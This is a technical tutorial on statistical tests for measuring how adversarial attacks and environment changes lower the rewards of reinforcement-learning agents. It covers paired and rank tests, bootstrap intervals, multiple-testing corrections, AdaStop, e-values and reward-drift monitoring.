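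The paired t-test uses only the differences within pairs to test the null hypothesis that the expected drop is zero. With n pairs, the statistic t is the mean drop divided by s_D / √n, where s_D is the standard deviation of the drops. The test has n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the eight agents, t is 0.1125 / 0.0599 = 1.88 with 7 degrees of freedom, so p = 0.10. The 95% confidence interval for the mean drop runs from −0.03 to 0.25.

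Only the paired t-test is valid here, because the same agents produced both sets of rewards. The two agents whose rewards collapsed under the attack had the highest rewards without it, so the correlation between agents' rewards with and without the attack is −0.71. Welch's t-test ignores this negative correlation, which makes its standard error too small.

Both t-tests also assume that the units are independent and that the means are roughly normally distributed. The second assumption fails when the sample is small and an attack makes a few agents' rewards collapse.

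Some researchers check whether the confidence intervals of the two conditions overlap instead of running a test. Patterson and colleagues point out that this check has low power, and that a paired t-test can detect differences it misses.

### Tests based on ranks

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares every unattacked reward with every attacked one and counts how often the unattacked reward is higher, counting a tie as half. The engineer's count is 54.5 out of 64, or 85%. The p-value is about 0.02, but the test isn't suitable for her data because it treats the two rows as independent.

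According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, the Mann-Whitney U test is a test of medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and differ in location. Otherwise, its null hypothesis is that a random value from one group has a 50% chance of exceeding a random value from the other. *Statistics decrypted* adds that the result can be significant even when the medians are identical. Textbooks still often describe it as a test of medians, as does *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*.

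A small p-value is therefore hard to interpret when an attack widens the spread of rewards. The standard p-value is also calculated assuming that the two distributions are identical, so unequal spreads can produce too many rejections even when the chance is 50%. The Brunner–Munzel test is a variant that allows for unequal spreads.

For paired runs, the equivalent is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

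1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
3. Compare this sum with the sums that would arise if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

All eight drops are positive, so the engineer gets the highest possible rank sum, 36. Of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the signs, only two are this extreme (all positive and all negative), so the exact p-value is 2/256 = 0.008. Some of her drops are tied, and software that switches to a normal approximation when there are ties would give about 0.01.

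The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely. It is a test of the median only if the differences are symmetric around their median, and the engineer's drops aren't. Like the Mann–Whitney test, it is often described as a test of the median without that condition. The test also takes little account of the size of a large drop, because it uses ranks. If agent 6 had lost 0.90 instead of 0.42, it would still have rank 8, and the p-value would be the same.

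### Permutation and sign-flip tests

A permutation test that ignores the pairs uses all 12,870 ways to divide the engineer's 16 rewards into two groups of eight. In 230 of them, the group means differ by at least 0.1125 in either direction, so the p-value is 230 / 12,870 = 0.018.

The null hypothesis is that the runs are exchangeable, as *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) defines it for its own permutation tests. This is a stronger claim than equal means. If an attack made rewards more variable without changing their average, the runs would not be exchangeable, and the test could reject the null for that reason alone. The engineer shouldn't use this version of the test because it breaks up her pairs.

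A sign-flip test keeps the pairs together by swapping labels only within a pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's difference. The p-value is the share of all 256 sign patterns that give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the observed one. Again only two patterns qualify, so p = 2/256 ≈ 0.008.

As in the signed-rank test, the null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero. If the two runs in a pair share every random draw, an attack that does nothing will produce differences of exactly zero. A few nonzero differences would then prove that the attack changed something, but not that it lowers the average reward.

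The number of pairs limits how small the p-value can be. Five pairs have 32 sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value of a sign-flip or signed-rank test can't be below 2/32 = 0.0625, however large the drops are. With six pairs, the minimum is 2/64 = 0.031.

With many pairs there are too many labellings to list, so software draws some at random. If w is the number drawn and b is the number of those that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value should be (b + 1) / (w + 1). The added 1 counts the observed labelling. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this formula is exact if no two of the labellings, including the observed one, are equivalent. Many programs instead report b / w. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this understates the p-value by about 1/w and can give zero, which can't happen when every labelling is listed.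 If none of 1,000 random labellings gives a result as extreme as the observed one, the p-value should be about 0.001.

Neither the sign-flip test nor the paired t-test can account for collapses in reward that are missing from the sample. Suppose an attack raises reward by about 0.02 for 90% of agents and lowers it by 0.18 for the rest, so the expected drop is zero. Then 43% of samples of eight agents will contain no collapse (0.9⁸). In those samples, if the small gains are nearly equal, both tests will show a statistically significant increase in reward.

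### Bootstrap intervals

If the engineer resamples her eight drops to bootstrap the mean, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.24. This interval excludes zero, so a bootstrap test rejects the null hypothesis of zero expected drop. But all eight drops are positive, so every resampled mean is positive too, and the interval could not have included zero.

The method assumes that the sample resembles the population. *How Many Random Seeds?* notes that this may be hard to achieve in practice. A sample with no collapses would give a narrow interval far below the true mean drop.

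Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, says bootstrap intervals are often the narrowest available but tend to be too narrow. Patterson and colleagues recommend them as the default for most comparisons unless the data allow a more powerful method, partly because safer methods can need many more runs. In one example, an interval that assumed almost nothing about the distribution needed as many as 1,000 runs to separate two algorithms, while the bootstrap needed 30. With eight agents, the t interval is the better choice because its multiplier at least allows for the small sample.

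### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions. For every reward level, it computes the shares of unattacked and attacked runs with rewards at or below that level. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares and ranges from 0 to 1. The null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, and the usual p-value assumes two independent samples.

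Four of the engineer's eight attacked rewards are at or below 0.84 and none of her eight unattacked ones are, so the distance is 0.5 and p = 0.28. The test can detect any kind of difference, but in small samples it isn't very sensitive to a difference in the mean.

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, used this test on automated stock traders. The attacker was another trader in the same simulated market. It could see the victim's trades and place orders that changed the market, but it couldn't see the victim's code or alter its inputs directly. To measure lost profit, Ataiefard and Hemmati ran the same market simulation twice in parallel, once with the attacker and once without.

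Three victims were each tested in three market configurations, and their average reward per step was measured in 50 episodes. In all nine combinations, the mean reward was positive without the attack and negative with it. The overall mean fell from 0.623 to −0.711.

| Victim | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.72 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Ensemble of three algorithms | 0.64 | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
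| Industrial agent | 0.54 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

These p-values are strong evidence that the attack changed each victim's distribution of rewards. The test doesn't show that the average fell, because a wider spread with the same average could also produce a large distance. The evidence for a fall comes from the means, for which the paper gives no standard deviations or confidence intervals. The 50 episodes come from particular trained agents, so the p-values don't extend to other agents trained in the same way.

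The p-values are exactly what the test gives for two independent samples of 50, so the calculation ignored any pairing. If the paired rewards were positively correlated, the evidence is stronger than the p-values indicate. Ignoring the pairing makes little difference with effects this large, but it could hide a smaller one. If rewards in 50 pairs had a correlation of 0.8 and the drop were 0.3 standard deviations of the rewards, a paired t-test would detect the drop about 91% of the time. Welch's test on the same runs would detect it about 14% of the time, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is usually no better at detecting a simple shift.

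### Why the tests disagree on the eight agents

| Test | Null hypothesis | Uses the pairs | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | The expected drop is zero | Yes | 0.10 |
| Signed-rank | Drops are symmetric around zero | Yes | 0.008 |
| Sign-flip | Drops are symmetric around zero | Yes | 0.008 |
| Welch's t | The expected rewards are equal | No | 0.056 |
| Mann–Whitney | Either reward is equally likely to be higher | No | 0.02 |
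| Unpaired permutation | The runs are exchangeable | No | 0.018 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | The distributions are identical | No | 0.28 |

Among the three tests that use the pairs, the paired t-test has by far the largest p-value because the two collapses increase the standard deviation of the drops more than they increase the mean. If agents 3 and 6 had lost only 0.02 and 0.03, the mean drop would fall to only 0.0225, but t would rise from 1.88 to 9.0 and the p-value would fall below 0.0001. The t-test result is therefore less significant because the attack did more harm. The signed-rank and sign-flip p-values are 0.008 in both cases because all eight drops are positive either way.

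The engineer has good evidence that the attack lowers reward consistently, since drops in all eight agents would be unlikely if gains and losses were equally common. She has much weaker evidence about the size of the average loss, because two agents account for most of that loss. Two collapses out of eight are compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. With this much variation between agents, she would need about 20 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a mean drop of 0.1125 with a paired t-test.

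She should choose a test before the experiment, based on what she wants to know. To estimate the average reward lost by agents trained this way, she should use the paired t-test and its confidence interval, even though the result is less impressive. To test whether the attack does consistent harm, she can use the sign-flip test. With so few agents, she should also publish all eight drops, because the mean and p-value don't show that two agents collapsed.

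### How often the tests go wrong

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) measured the error rates of most of these tests in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They drew samples from three simulated distributions, one normal, one skewed (log-normal) and one with two peaks. They also ran two training algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on the HalfCheetah task and drew samples from those results.

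To measure false positives, they gave both groups the same mean, or the same median for the rank tests, and counted how often each test found a difference at the 0.05 level:

| The two distributions | Welch's t and Student's t | Mann–Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| Two peaks each, one with double the standard deviation | Slightly above 5% with fewer than 10 seeds | Above 10% at every sample size |
| Both skewed, one with double the standard deviation | About 7%, even with 50 seeds | 5% or less with more than 10 seeds |
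| One normal, one skewed with double the standard deviation | About 10%, even with large samples | Very high, and rising with sample size |

The last row most closely resembles an attack that makes a few agents collapse. The Mann–Whitney result there depends partly on how the null hypothesis is defined. The test's null hypothesis is that each group has a 50% chance of producing the higher value. This can be false even when the medians are equal, so the test may be correct to reject it, and it does so more often as the sample grows.

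Rank tests did well when both groups' distributions had the same skewed shape. With 20 seeds and an effect size of 1, the Mann–Whitney test detected the difference 98% of the time, compared with 86% for Welch's test. This advantage may not apply to attacks, because an attack usually changes the shape of the distribution.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test, with a stricter threshold such as 0.01 instead of 0.05 when the distributions might not be normal. This is sensible for unpaired runs. But they only doubled the standard deviation, whereas the attack on the engineer's agents more than tripled it, so even the stricter threshold may not be enough in some cases.

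They also measured power. For normal distributions with equal spreads and an effect size of 1 (the difference in means divided by the two groups' pooled standard deviation), Welch's test detected the difference 27% of the time with 5 seeds per group, 55% with 10 and 86% with 20. SAC's advantage over TD3 had an effect size of 0.93, and detecting it 80% of the time took 10 to 15 seeds. With 5 seeds, the effect would have had to be three to four times larger.

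These figures are for unpaired samples. An experimenter can often pair samples by running the same agent with and without an attack, although Colas and colleagues treat pairing as inapplicable when comparing algorithms. If the correlation within pairs is 0.8, a paired t-test with five agents detects an effect size of 1 about 75% of the time, compared with 27% for Welch's test on five unpaired runs per group.

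The t formula printed in the paper is wrong because it omits the sample size. It divides the difference in means by the pooled standard deviation, but for N runs in each group, that result must also be multiplied by √(N/2). For the eight agents, the printed formula would give 1.11 instead of 2.22, and the value would not grow with more agents. The mistake probably didn't affect the simulations, because the paper lists a standard software library for the t-tests.

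#### Permutation tests with few seeds

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than 10 seeds because they found too many false positives in very small samples. An exact permutation test can't have this problem if the runs are exchangeable. With three runs in each group, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two groups' labels gives a difference of the same size, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2/20 = 0.10 and the test can't reject at 0.05. Yet in their simulations, the permutation test detected an effect size of 1 in 25% of comparisons with three runs per group and 46% of those with two.

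Their program probably didn't count labellings that tied with the observed one, so the p-value could be zero. Counting them, as the exact test does, removes the excess false positives. The warning therefore applies to their program, not to permutation tests in general. Small samples are still a problem for the exact test because they leave it with little or no power.

### Results over several tasks

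Researchers often attack agents on a whole set of games and want one overall result. A few games with very large scores can dominate the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap interval:

1. Rescale the scores on each task. For Atari games, 0 is usually the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 that of an average human.
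2. Pool the scores from all runs on all tasks, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.
3. For the interval, draw runs with replacement separately within each task, so that every task keeps the same number of runs, and calculate the interquartile mean again.
4. Repeat the third step many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If attacked and unattacked runs share agents, the experimenter should draw whole pairs in the third step and calculate the change each time.

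Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals on 26 Atari games, using 200 runs of one algorithm to approximate the true score. With 10 runs per game, about 95% of the intervals contained it, as they should. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. The advice against bootstrapping small samples still holds for an experimenter with one task, because 10 runs would give only 10 scores, compared with 260 across the 26 games. The interval also describes only those 26 games, because the procedure never resamples the games to estimate how the result would vary on others.

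The interquartile mean of the engineer's eight drops is 0.025 because trimming removes both collapses. The same can happen across tasks. If an attack destroyed the agent's performance in 6 of 26 games and had no effect in the others, the interquartile mean of the drops would be zero.

Patterson and colleagues object to this kind of trimming even when there is no attack. In almost every environment they tried, a few agents trained with the DQN algorithm failed catastrophically. Some flew off into space in a lunar landing task, and others learned to jump off a cliff. Trimming those runs would hide a weakness of the algorithm. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across many environments, where very easy or very hard games would otherwise distort the average.

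For attacks, rare collapses are often the most important result, so any trimmed figure should be reported with the mean drop. Agarwal and colleagues also propose two measures that include these collapses. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each level. In the engineer's data, all eight agents score above 0.8 without the attack, but only six do with it. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Scores above the target count as no shortfall, so a large gain in one game can't offset a collapse in another.

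They advise against significance tests altogether and prefer intervals, partly because a test reduces the evidence to a yes or no. An interval for the mean drop contains more information than a p-value but depends on the same assumptions. The paired t-test and the t interval for the eight agents are the same calculation, so a sample that gives a misleading result with one will also do so with the other.

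### Intervals from a small number of runs

Many papers report the mean plus or minus two standard errors and call it a 95% confidence interval. This is accurate only for large samples. With few runs, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain, so the multiplier has to be larger than two. The table shows how often each type of interval would contain the true mean if the data were normal. The bootstrap figures are approximate.

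| Runs | Correct multiplier for 95% | Coverage of ±2 standard errors | Coverage of a percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 82% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 88% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 94% | 93% |

Sasnauskas and colleagues use a margin of two standard errors over 10 replications, so their "95%" intervals contain the true mean only about 92% of the time. Readers can correct this by multiplying each margin by 2.26 / 2 = 1.13. The regret of Thompson sampling under the adaptive attack then becomes 104.2 ± 30.2 instead of 104.2 ± 26.7, which is still far above the regret of about 9 without an attack. The correction matters more for close comparisons and for papers with only three or five runs. If the results are skewed, even the corrected interval can miss the true mean too often.

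## Testing many windows or testing repeatedly

A 5% false positive rate applies to a single test. Suppose the engineer doesn't know when the attack might lower reward, so she divides each run into ten windows and tests each one at the 0.05 level. If the attack has no effect and the windows are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. She has a 40% chance of at least one significant difference, and a 22% chance of at least one in which the attack seems to lower reward. With twenty windows, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

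The problem is harder to notice when a researcher runs only one test but chooses the window after looking at the reward curves, because readers can't tell how many other windows she passed over. A 1,000-step episode contains 951 overlapping windows of 50 steps, and picking the one with the widest gap amounts to searching them all. If rewards at different steps were independent, the strongest of these windows would look significant more than 90% of the time even when the attack has no effect.

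Fixing the window in advance avoids the problem. If she wants to search many windows for harm, she can choose the window on one set of runs and test it on new ones, or correct for testing many windows.

### Bonferroni and Holm

Corrections usually aim to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, distinguish weak control, which limits this rate only when every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which limits it whichever null hypotheses are true. Strong control matters here because an attack may lower reward in some windows and not in others.

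The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten windows, the engineer calls a result significant only if its p-value is at most 0.005. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the ten separate probabilities, which is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, however the windows are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k for k tests, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose five windows give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.40. Bonferroni compares all five with 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm compares 0.004 with 0.01 and 0.011 with 0.0125, so both are significant. It stops at 0.020 because that is above the third threshold,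 0.0167.

Both methods can make a small experiment useless. With eight pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value that a sign-flip test can produce is 0.008, so the engineer could never get below the 0.005 threshold for ten windows, whatever the attack did.

They are also too strict when the windows are correlated, because the false positives then tend to occur together. The table shows this for ten windows with normally distributed test statistics.

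| Correlation between any two windows | Actual family-wise error rate of Bonferroni | Threshold per window that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05 |

### A permutation test on the largest statistic

The engineer doesn't know the correlation between her windows, but she can use a permutation test that accounts for it automatically. With paired runs, it works like this:

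1. For each agent and each window, calculate the reward drop.
2. For each window, divide the mean drop by its standard error to get a t statistic. Keep the largest of these, ignoring signs.
3. Choose some of the agents and swap their attacked and unattacked labels. This reverses the sign of an agent's drop in every window at once.
4. Recalculate all the t statistics and again keep only the largest.
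5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of agents, or for a large random sample that includes the original labelling.
6. The p-value is the share of labellings whose largest statistic is at least as large as the real one.

The comparison is fair because every relabelled dataset gets the same search as the real one. Swapping an agent's labels for the whole run also preserves the relationship between its windows. If two windows overlap almost entirely, their statistics rise and fall together in the relabelled data too, so including the second window barely raises the largest value or the threshold for significance. She could include all 951 windows of 50 steps and then legitimately pick the one with the widest gap.

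Dividing by the standard error in step 2 puts the windows on a common scale. If she used the raw mean drops, most of the largest values would come from the noisiest window and would hide a small, consistent drop in another window.

With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008, no matter how many windows she searches, so she can get a significant result where the Bonferroni correction made one impossible.

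To find out which windows are significant, she can use the step-down procedure that Mathieu and colleagues take from Romano and Wolf. If the largest statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the relabelled maxima, she declares its window significant, removes it, and repeats the test on the rest until a test finds no significant window. Mathieu and colleagues prefer this procedure to the Bonferroni correction because it implicitly estimates how the statistics depend on one another.

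### Adding seeds until the result is significant

Suppose the engineer tests five pairs of runs, gets p = 0.09, and trains five more agents. If she keeps adding agents and retesting until the p-value falls below 0.05, each test is another opportunity for a false positive. The tests share most of their data, so the false positive rate grows more slowly than with independent windows. For normally distributed data and equal batches, it is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten. If she continued indefinitely, she would eventually get a significant result even if the attack had no effect.

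Statisticians solved the same problem in clinical trials by planning the interim tests in advance. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes these plans as ways to divide a limited allowed false-positive rate among the tests. Pocock's method uses the same p-value threshold every time, which is about 0.016 for five tests. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict early on and keeps most of the allowed rate for the end, when there is more data. Its thresholds for five tests are about 0.000005, 0.001, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. Both methods assume independent, normally distributed data, which poorly describes agents that sometimes collapse.

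### AdaStop

Mathieu and colleagues' method, AdaStop, uses permutations instead of assuming normality. It compares training algorithms whose settings are fixed, and each score comes from a separately trained agent, so the training seed is the unit of replication. An experimenter could use it to compare clean training with poisoned training.

She first chooses the batch size N and the maximum number of batches K. With two conditions, the procedure is as follows:

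1. Train N agents in each condition and calculate the absolute difference between the two sums of scores.
2. Shuffle the condition labels in every possible way, or in about 10,000 random ways, and recalculate the difference each time.
3. Set a threshold that at most a share 0.05/K of the shuffles exceed. If the real difference exceeds it, stop and reject the null hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, train N more agents in each condition. Shuffle the labels within each batch separately and add up the differences over all batches.
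5. Set a new threshold in the same way, counting only shuffles that would not already have stopped the experiment. Continue until a test rejects or K batches are complete.

With N = 5 and K = 5, each test may use 1% of the error budget. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five, but swapping the groups gives the same absolute difference, which leaves 126 distinct divisions. One percent of 126 is 1.26, which the procedure rounds down to 1. The experimenter can therefore stop after the first batch only if the real division gives the largest difference of the 126. The procedure carries the unused part of the budget over to the next test.

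With more than two conditions, AdaStop uses the largest statistic over all comparisons and the step-down procedure, so its error guarantee covers both the repeated tests and the multiple comparisons. Mathieu and colleagues prove that the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, even with small samples, when the null hypothesis is that the score distributions are identical. When the null hypothesis is only that the means are equal, they prove that the rate approaches 5% as the batches grow, but only for two conditions.

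The difference between these guarantees can be large. In simulations with N = 5 and K = 5, the false positive rate rose to almost 10% when Mathieu and colleagues compared a normal distribution with one that had two equal peaks and the same mean. It reached 20% when the second distribution instead had 90% of its scores slightly below the mean and 10% far above it. An attack that helps most agents slightly but makes one in ten collapse would produce the mirror image of this case, so the test should make as many errors there. Mathieu and colleagues consider 20% acceptable for such a hard case, but an experimenter who wants to claim a drop in average reward may disagree. Mathieu and colleagues advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30.

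AdaStop can save some training. Mathieu and colleagues tested it on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published. With up to five batches of four runs (N = 4, K = 5), AdaStop detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per algorithm on average, out of a possible 20. The standard tests needed 15 runs for 80% power. Very small batches don't work because they leave too few ways to shuffle the labels. With one run per batch and up to three batches, the power was zero.

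They also compared four algorithms on five MuJoCo tasks with N = 5 and K = 6, so each algorithm got between 5 and 30 runs per task. On HalfCheetah, five runs were enough to decide every comparison involving SAC. The comparisons that used all 30 runs were those in which AdaStop found no difference. Of the 18 papers with MuJoCo experiments that they found at a 2022 machine learning conference, 11 used only three to five runs.

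AdaStop treats the two groups as unrelated, so it doesn't benefit from paired data. An experimenter could flip signs within pairs instead of shuffling all the labels in a batch. The same reasoning should apply, but Mathieu and colleagues didn't test this version.

### Stopping at any moment

AdaStop requires a maximum number of runs and a fixed batch size. Anytime-valid methods, which use e-values, let the experimenter check the results after every run and stop at any time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares it to a gambler's winnings in a game that is fair under the null, so large winnings are evidence against the null.

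The engineer can play such a game with her pairs of runs. She starts with 1 unit of money. Before each new pair, she bets that the agent will earn less under attack. If it does, she multiplies her money by 1.6, and if it earns more, she multiplies it by 0.4. Under the null hypothesis that both outcomes are equally likely, the expected multiplier is (1.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 1, so the game is fair. She rejects the null if her money ever reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 in a fair game is at most 5%, however long she plays. In this game, the exact chance is about 3.7%, because whenever her money gets to 20, it overshoots.

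All eight of her agents lost reward under attack. Her money would have reached 1.6⁷ = 26.8 after the seventh agent, so she could have stopped there. A one-sided sign test, which also counts only how many agents lost reward, would have been significant with five losses out of five (p = 0.031). But that p-value would be valid only if she had planned to test exactly five agents.

The multipliers come from the alternative that the attack lowers reward in 80% of pairs. Under that alternative, a loss of reward is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely as under the null, and a gain is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. The engineer's money is therefore a likelihood ratio, the probability of her results under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this kind of test is equivalent to Wald's sequential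 probability ratio test from the 1940s without its rule for accepting the null.

The freedom to stop at any time costs power. The table assumes that the attack really does lower reward in 80% of pairs.

| Test | Maximum pairs | Chance of detecting the harm | Average pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test, run once at the end | 16 | 80% | 16 |
| Betting, checked after every pair | 16 | 65% | 13 |
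| Betting, checked after every pair | 25 | 84% | 15 |

To match the sign test's power, the engineer must be prepared to run about 50% more pairs, but she often stops early, so the average number of pairs is about the same. She can't avoid the loss of power by choosing another kind of anytime-valid method. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), methods based on e-values are the only admissible ones for this purpose, meaning that one of them can match or improve on any other valid method.

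If the attack lowered reward in only 65% of pairs, these multipliers would be a bad bet. Her money would shrink in the long run, and she would have about a 20% chance of never reaching 20. She can reduce this risk by splitting the starting money between several bets, or by changing the bet as results arrive, as long as she sets each bet before seeing the next pair.

This game also doesn't account for the size of each drop. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) derives sequential tests of whether one policy has a higher average value than another, but for simpler problems where actions don't affect later states.

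*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) notes that the average of two e-values is also an e-value. The same is true of ten, even if they come from overlapping windows, so the engineer could average them and compare the result with 20 to test whether the attack had any effect.

### Monitoring an agent while it runs

So far, the experimenter has known when the attack was on, but the operator of a working building controller doesn't know when one might begin. He has one fixed agent and no unattacked run of the same week for comparison. He needs an alarm that goes off soon after rewards fall but rarely goes off otherwise.

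Greenberg and Mannor developed a method for testing repeatedly. The operator first records a "reference dataset" of many episodes under conditions he trusts. He then compares the agent's recent rewards with the rewards in this dataset several times per episode. The method uses only the rewards, so he doesn't need a model of the environment or access to the policy.

Monitoring the average reward over recent episodes wastes information because some time steps are much noisier than others. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found that the variance of the reward changed over the episode and that correlations lasted for hundreds of steps. The correlation between two steps also depended on when in the episode they occurred, whereas the autocorrelation formulas for a single long run assume it depends only on how far apart they are.

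They therefore estimate a covariance matrix, Σ, from the reference episodes. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance across episodes between the rewards at steps i and j, and the diagonal contains the variances. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the matrix would have a million entries, so they first average the rewards over short blocks. In HalfCheetah, blocks of 25 steps reduce the matrix to 40 by 40. They used 10,000 reference episodes there but found that 300 gave reasonable results.

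### The best weights for a uniform drop

Suppose the rewards are jointly normal and something lowers the expected reward by the same amount, ε, at every step without changing the covariances. The most powerful test compares the likelihood of the data with and without the drop. Let x be the list of observed rewards, μ their usual averages and **1** a list of ones. Twice the logarithm of the likelihood without the drop, divided by the likelihood with it, is

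2ε × **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ε² × **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**.

The data appear only in **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is a weighted sum of the rewards. Each step's weight is the sum of one column of Σ⁻¹. A low weighted sum is evidence of a drop of any size, so the operator doesn't need to know ε. If the steps are uncorrelated, each weight is 1 divided by that step's variance, so noisier steps count for less.

Without normality, the weighted sum may no longer be the best statistic. But Greenberg and Mannor prove that, for a uniform drop and many episodes, it is at least as powerful as the plain mean. For episodes of T steps, they measure the advantage by

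G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**) × (**1**ᵀΣ**1**) / T².

With many episodes, the plain mean needs G² times as many episodes for the same power. For example, if an episode has two uncorrelated steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, then **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1** = 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and **1**ᵀΣ**1** = 1 + 100 = 101, so G² = 1.01 × 101 / 4 = 25.5.

A drop of 1 at both steps shows where this number comes from. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is √101, or about 10, so the drop is 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum multiplies the second step's reward by 0.01. It falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the drop is 1.005 standard deviations, about five times as large. With ten episodes, a one-sided 5% test detects the drop 15% of the time using the plain sum and 94% of the time using the weighted sum.

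Greenberg and Mannor also write G² as 1 plus a weighted sum of squared differences between the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances along its independent directions. The weights in this sum are never negative, so G² is never below 1. They can be zero, however, so a difference between eigenvalues doesn't always give an advantage. Greenberg and Mannor state that all the weights are positive, but two steps with equal variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 are a counterexample. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, yet the best weights for the steps are equal and G² is exactly 1.

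### Setting the false alarm rate

The operator tests many times per episode, so he needs a stricter threshold than 0.05 for each test. Greenberg and Mannor set it with a bootstrap:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference dataset, with replacement, and join them into an artificial run as long as the planned monitoring period, plus enough earlier episodes for the first test.
2. Run every planned test on this artificial run and keep the smallest p-value.
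3. Repeat many times.
4. Use the 5th percentile of these smallest p-values as the threshold for each test.

If nothing changes, about 5% of monitoring periods will then contain a false alarm. Like the permutation test on the largest statistic, this method accounts for overlapping tests by running the same search on artificial data. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them, but assumes that separate episodes are independent. The operator can also run several kinds of test at once, or look back over both short and long stretches of episodes, because the bootstrap includes all of these tests.

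The 5% false alarm rate applies to one monitoring period, which was 50 episodes in HalfCheetah. Over 1,000 episodes, or 20 such periods, the chance of at least one false alarm would be roughly 64%. An operator who plans to run the agent for a year therefore has to set a lower rate for each period.

### Results in three simulated tasks

Greenberg and Mannor used the A2C algorithm to train an agent for each of three tasks, recorded each agent's rewards, and then changed the environment. They ran 100 monitoring periods for each change.

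| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes monitored | Episodes each test looked back | Tests per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 and 50 | 40 |
| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 | 10 |

The changes included a higher control cost (the penalty for using force), random noise in the pendulum's actions, a different pole length or leg size, and different mass or gravity. Greenberg and Mannor compared the weighted sum with the plain mean and two established methods, CUSUM and Hotelling's test. They also tried a version for drops that affect only 90% of the steps, and a mixed test that combined this version with the plain mean and Hotelling's test.

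All the tests had false alarm rates close to 5%, although the rewards were clearly not normal or independent. The new tests detected higher control costs in all three tasks, and noise in Pendulum, in 100% of the monitoring periods, usually within a few episodes. The three standard tests detected these changes very poorly. In Pendulum, the plain mean failed to detect a control cost raised to 300% of its original value. The plain mean gives every step the same weight, although the variance of the reward at some steps in Pendulum was up to 100,000 times the variance at others.

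In HalfCheetah, the later steps were noisier. For some changes, the standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full episodes, because the extra data added more noise than information.

The weighted sum can also raise an alarm when the average reward has not fallen. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum's pole, it detected lower rewards at the heavily weighted steps even when the mean reward over the whole run had risen. When they lengthened the pole, some rewards fell while the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the weighted sum did badly. Only the mixed test worked well in every case. The detection rates come from only one trained agent per task.

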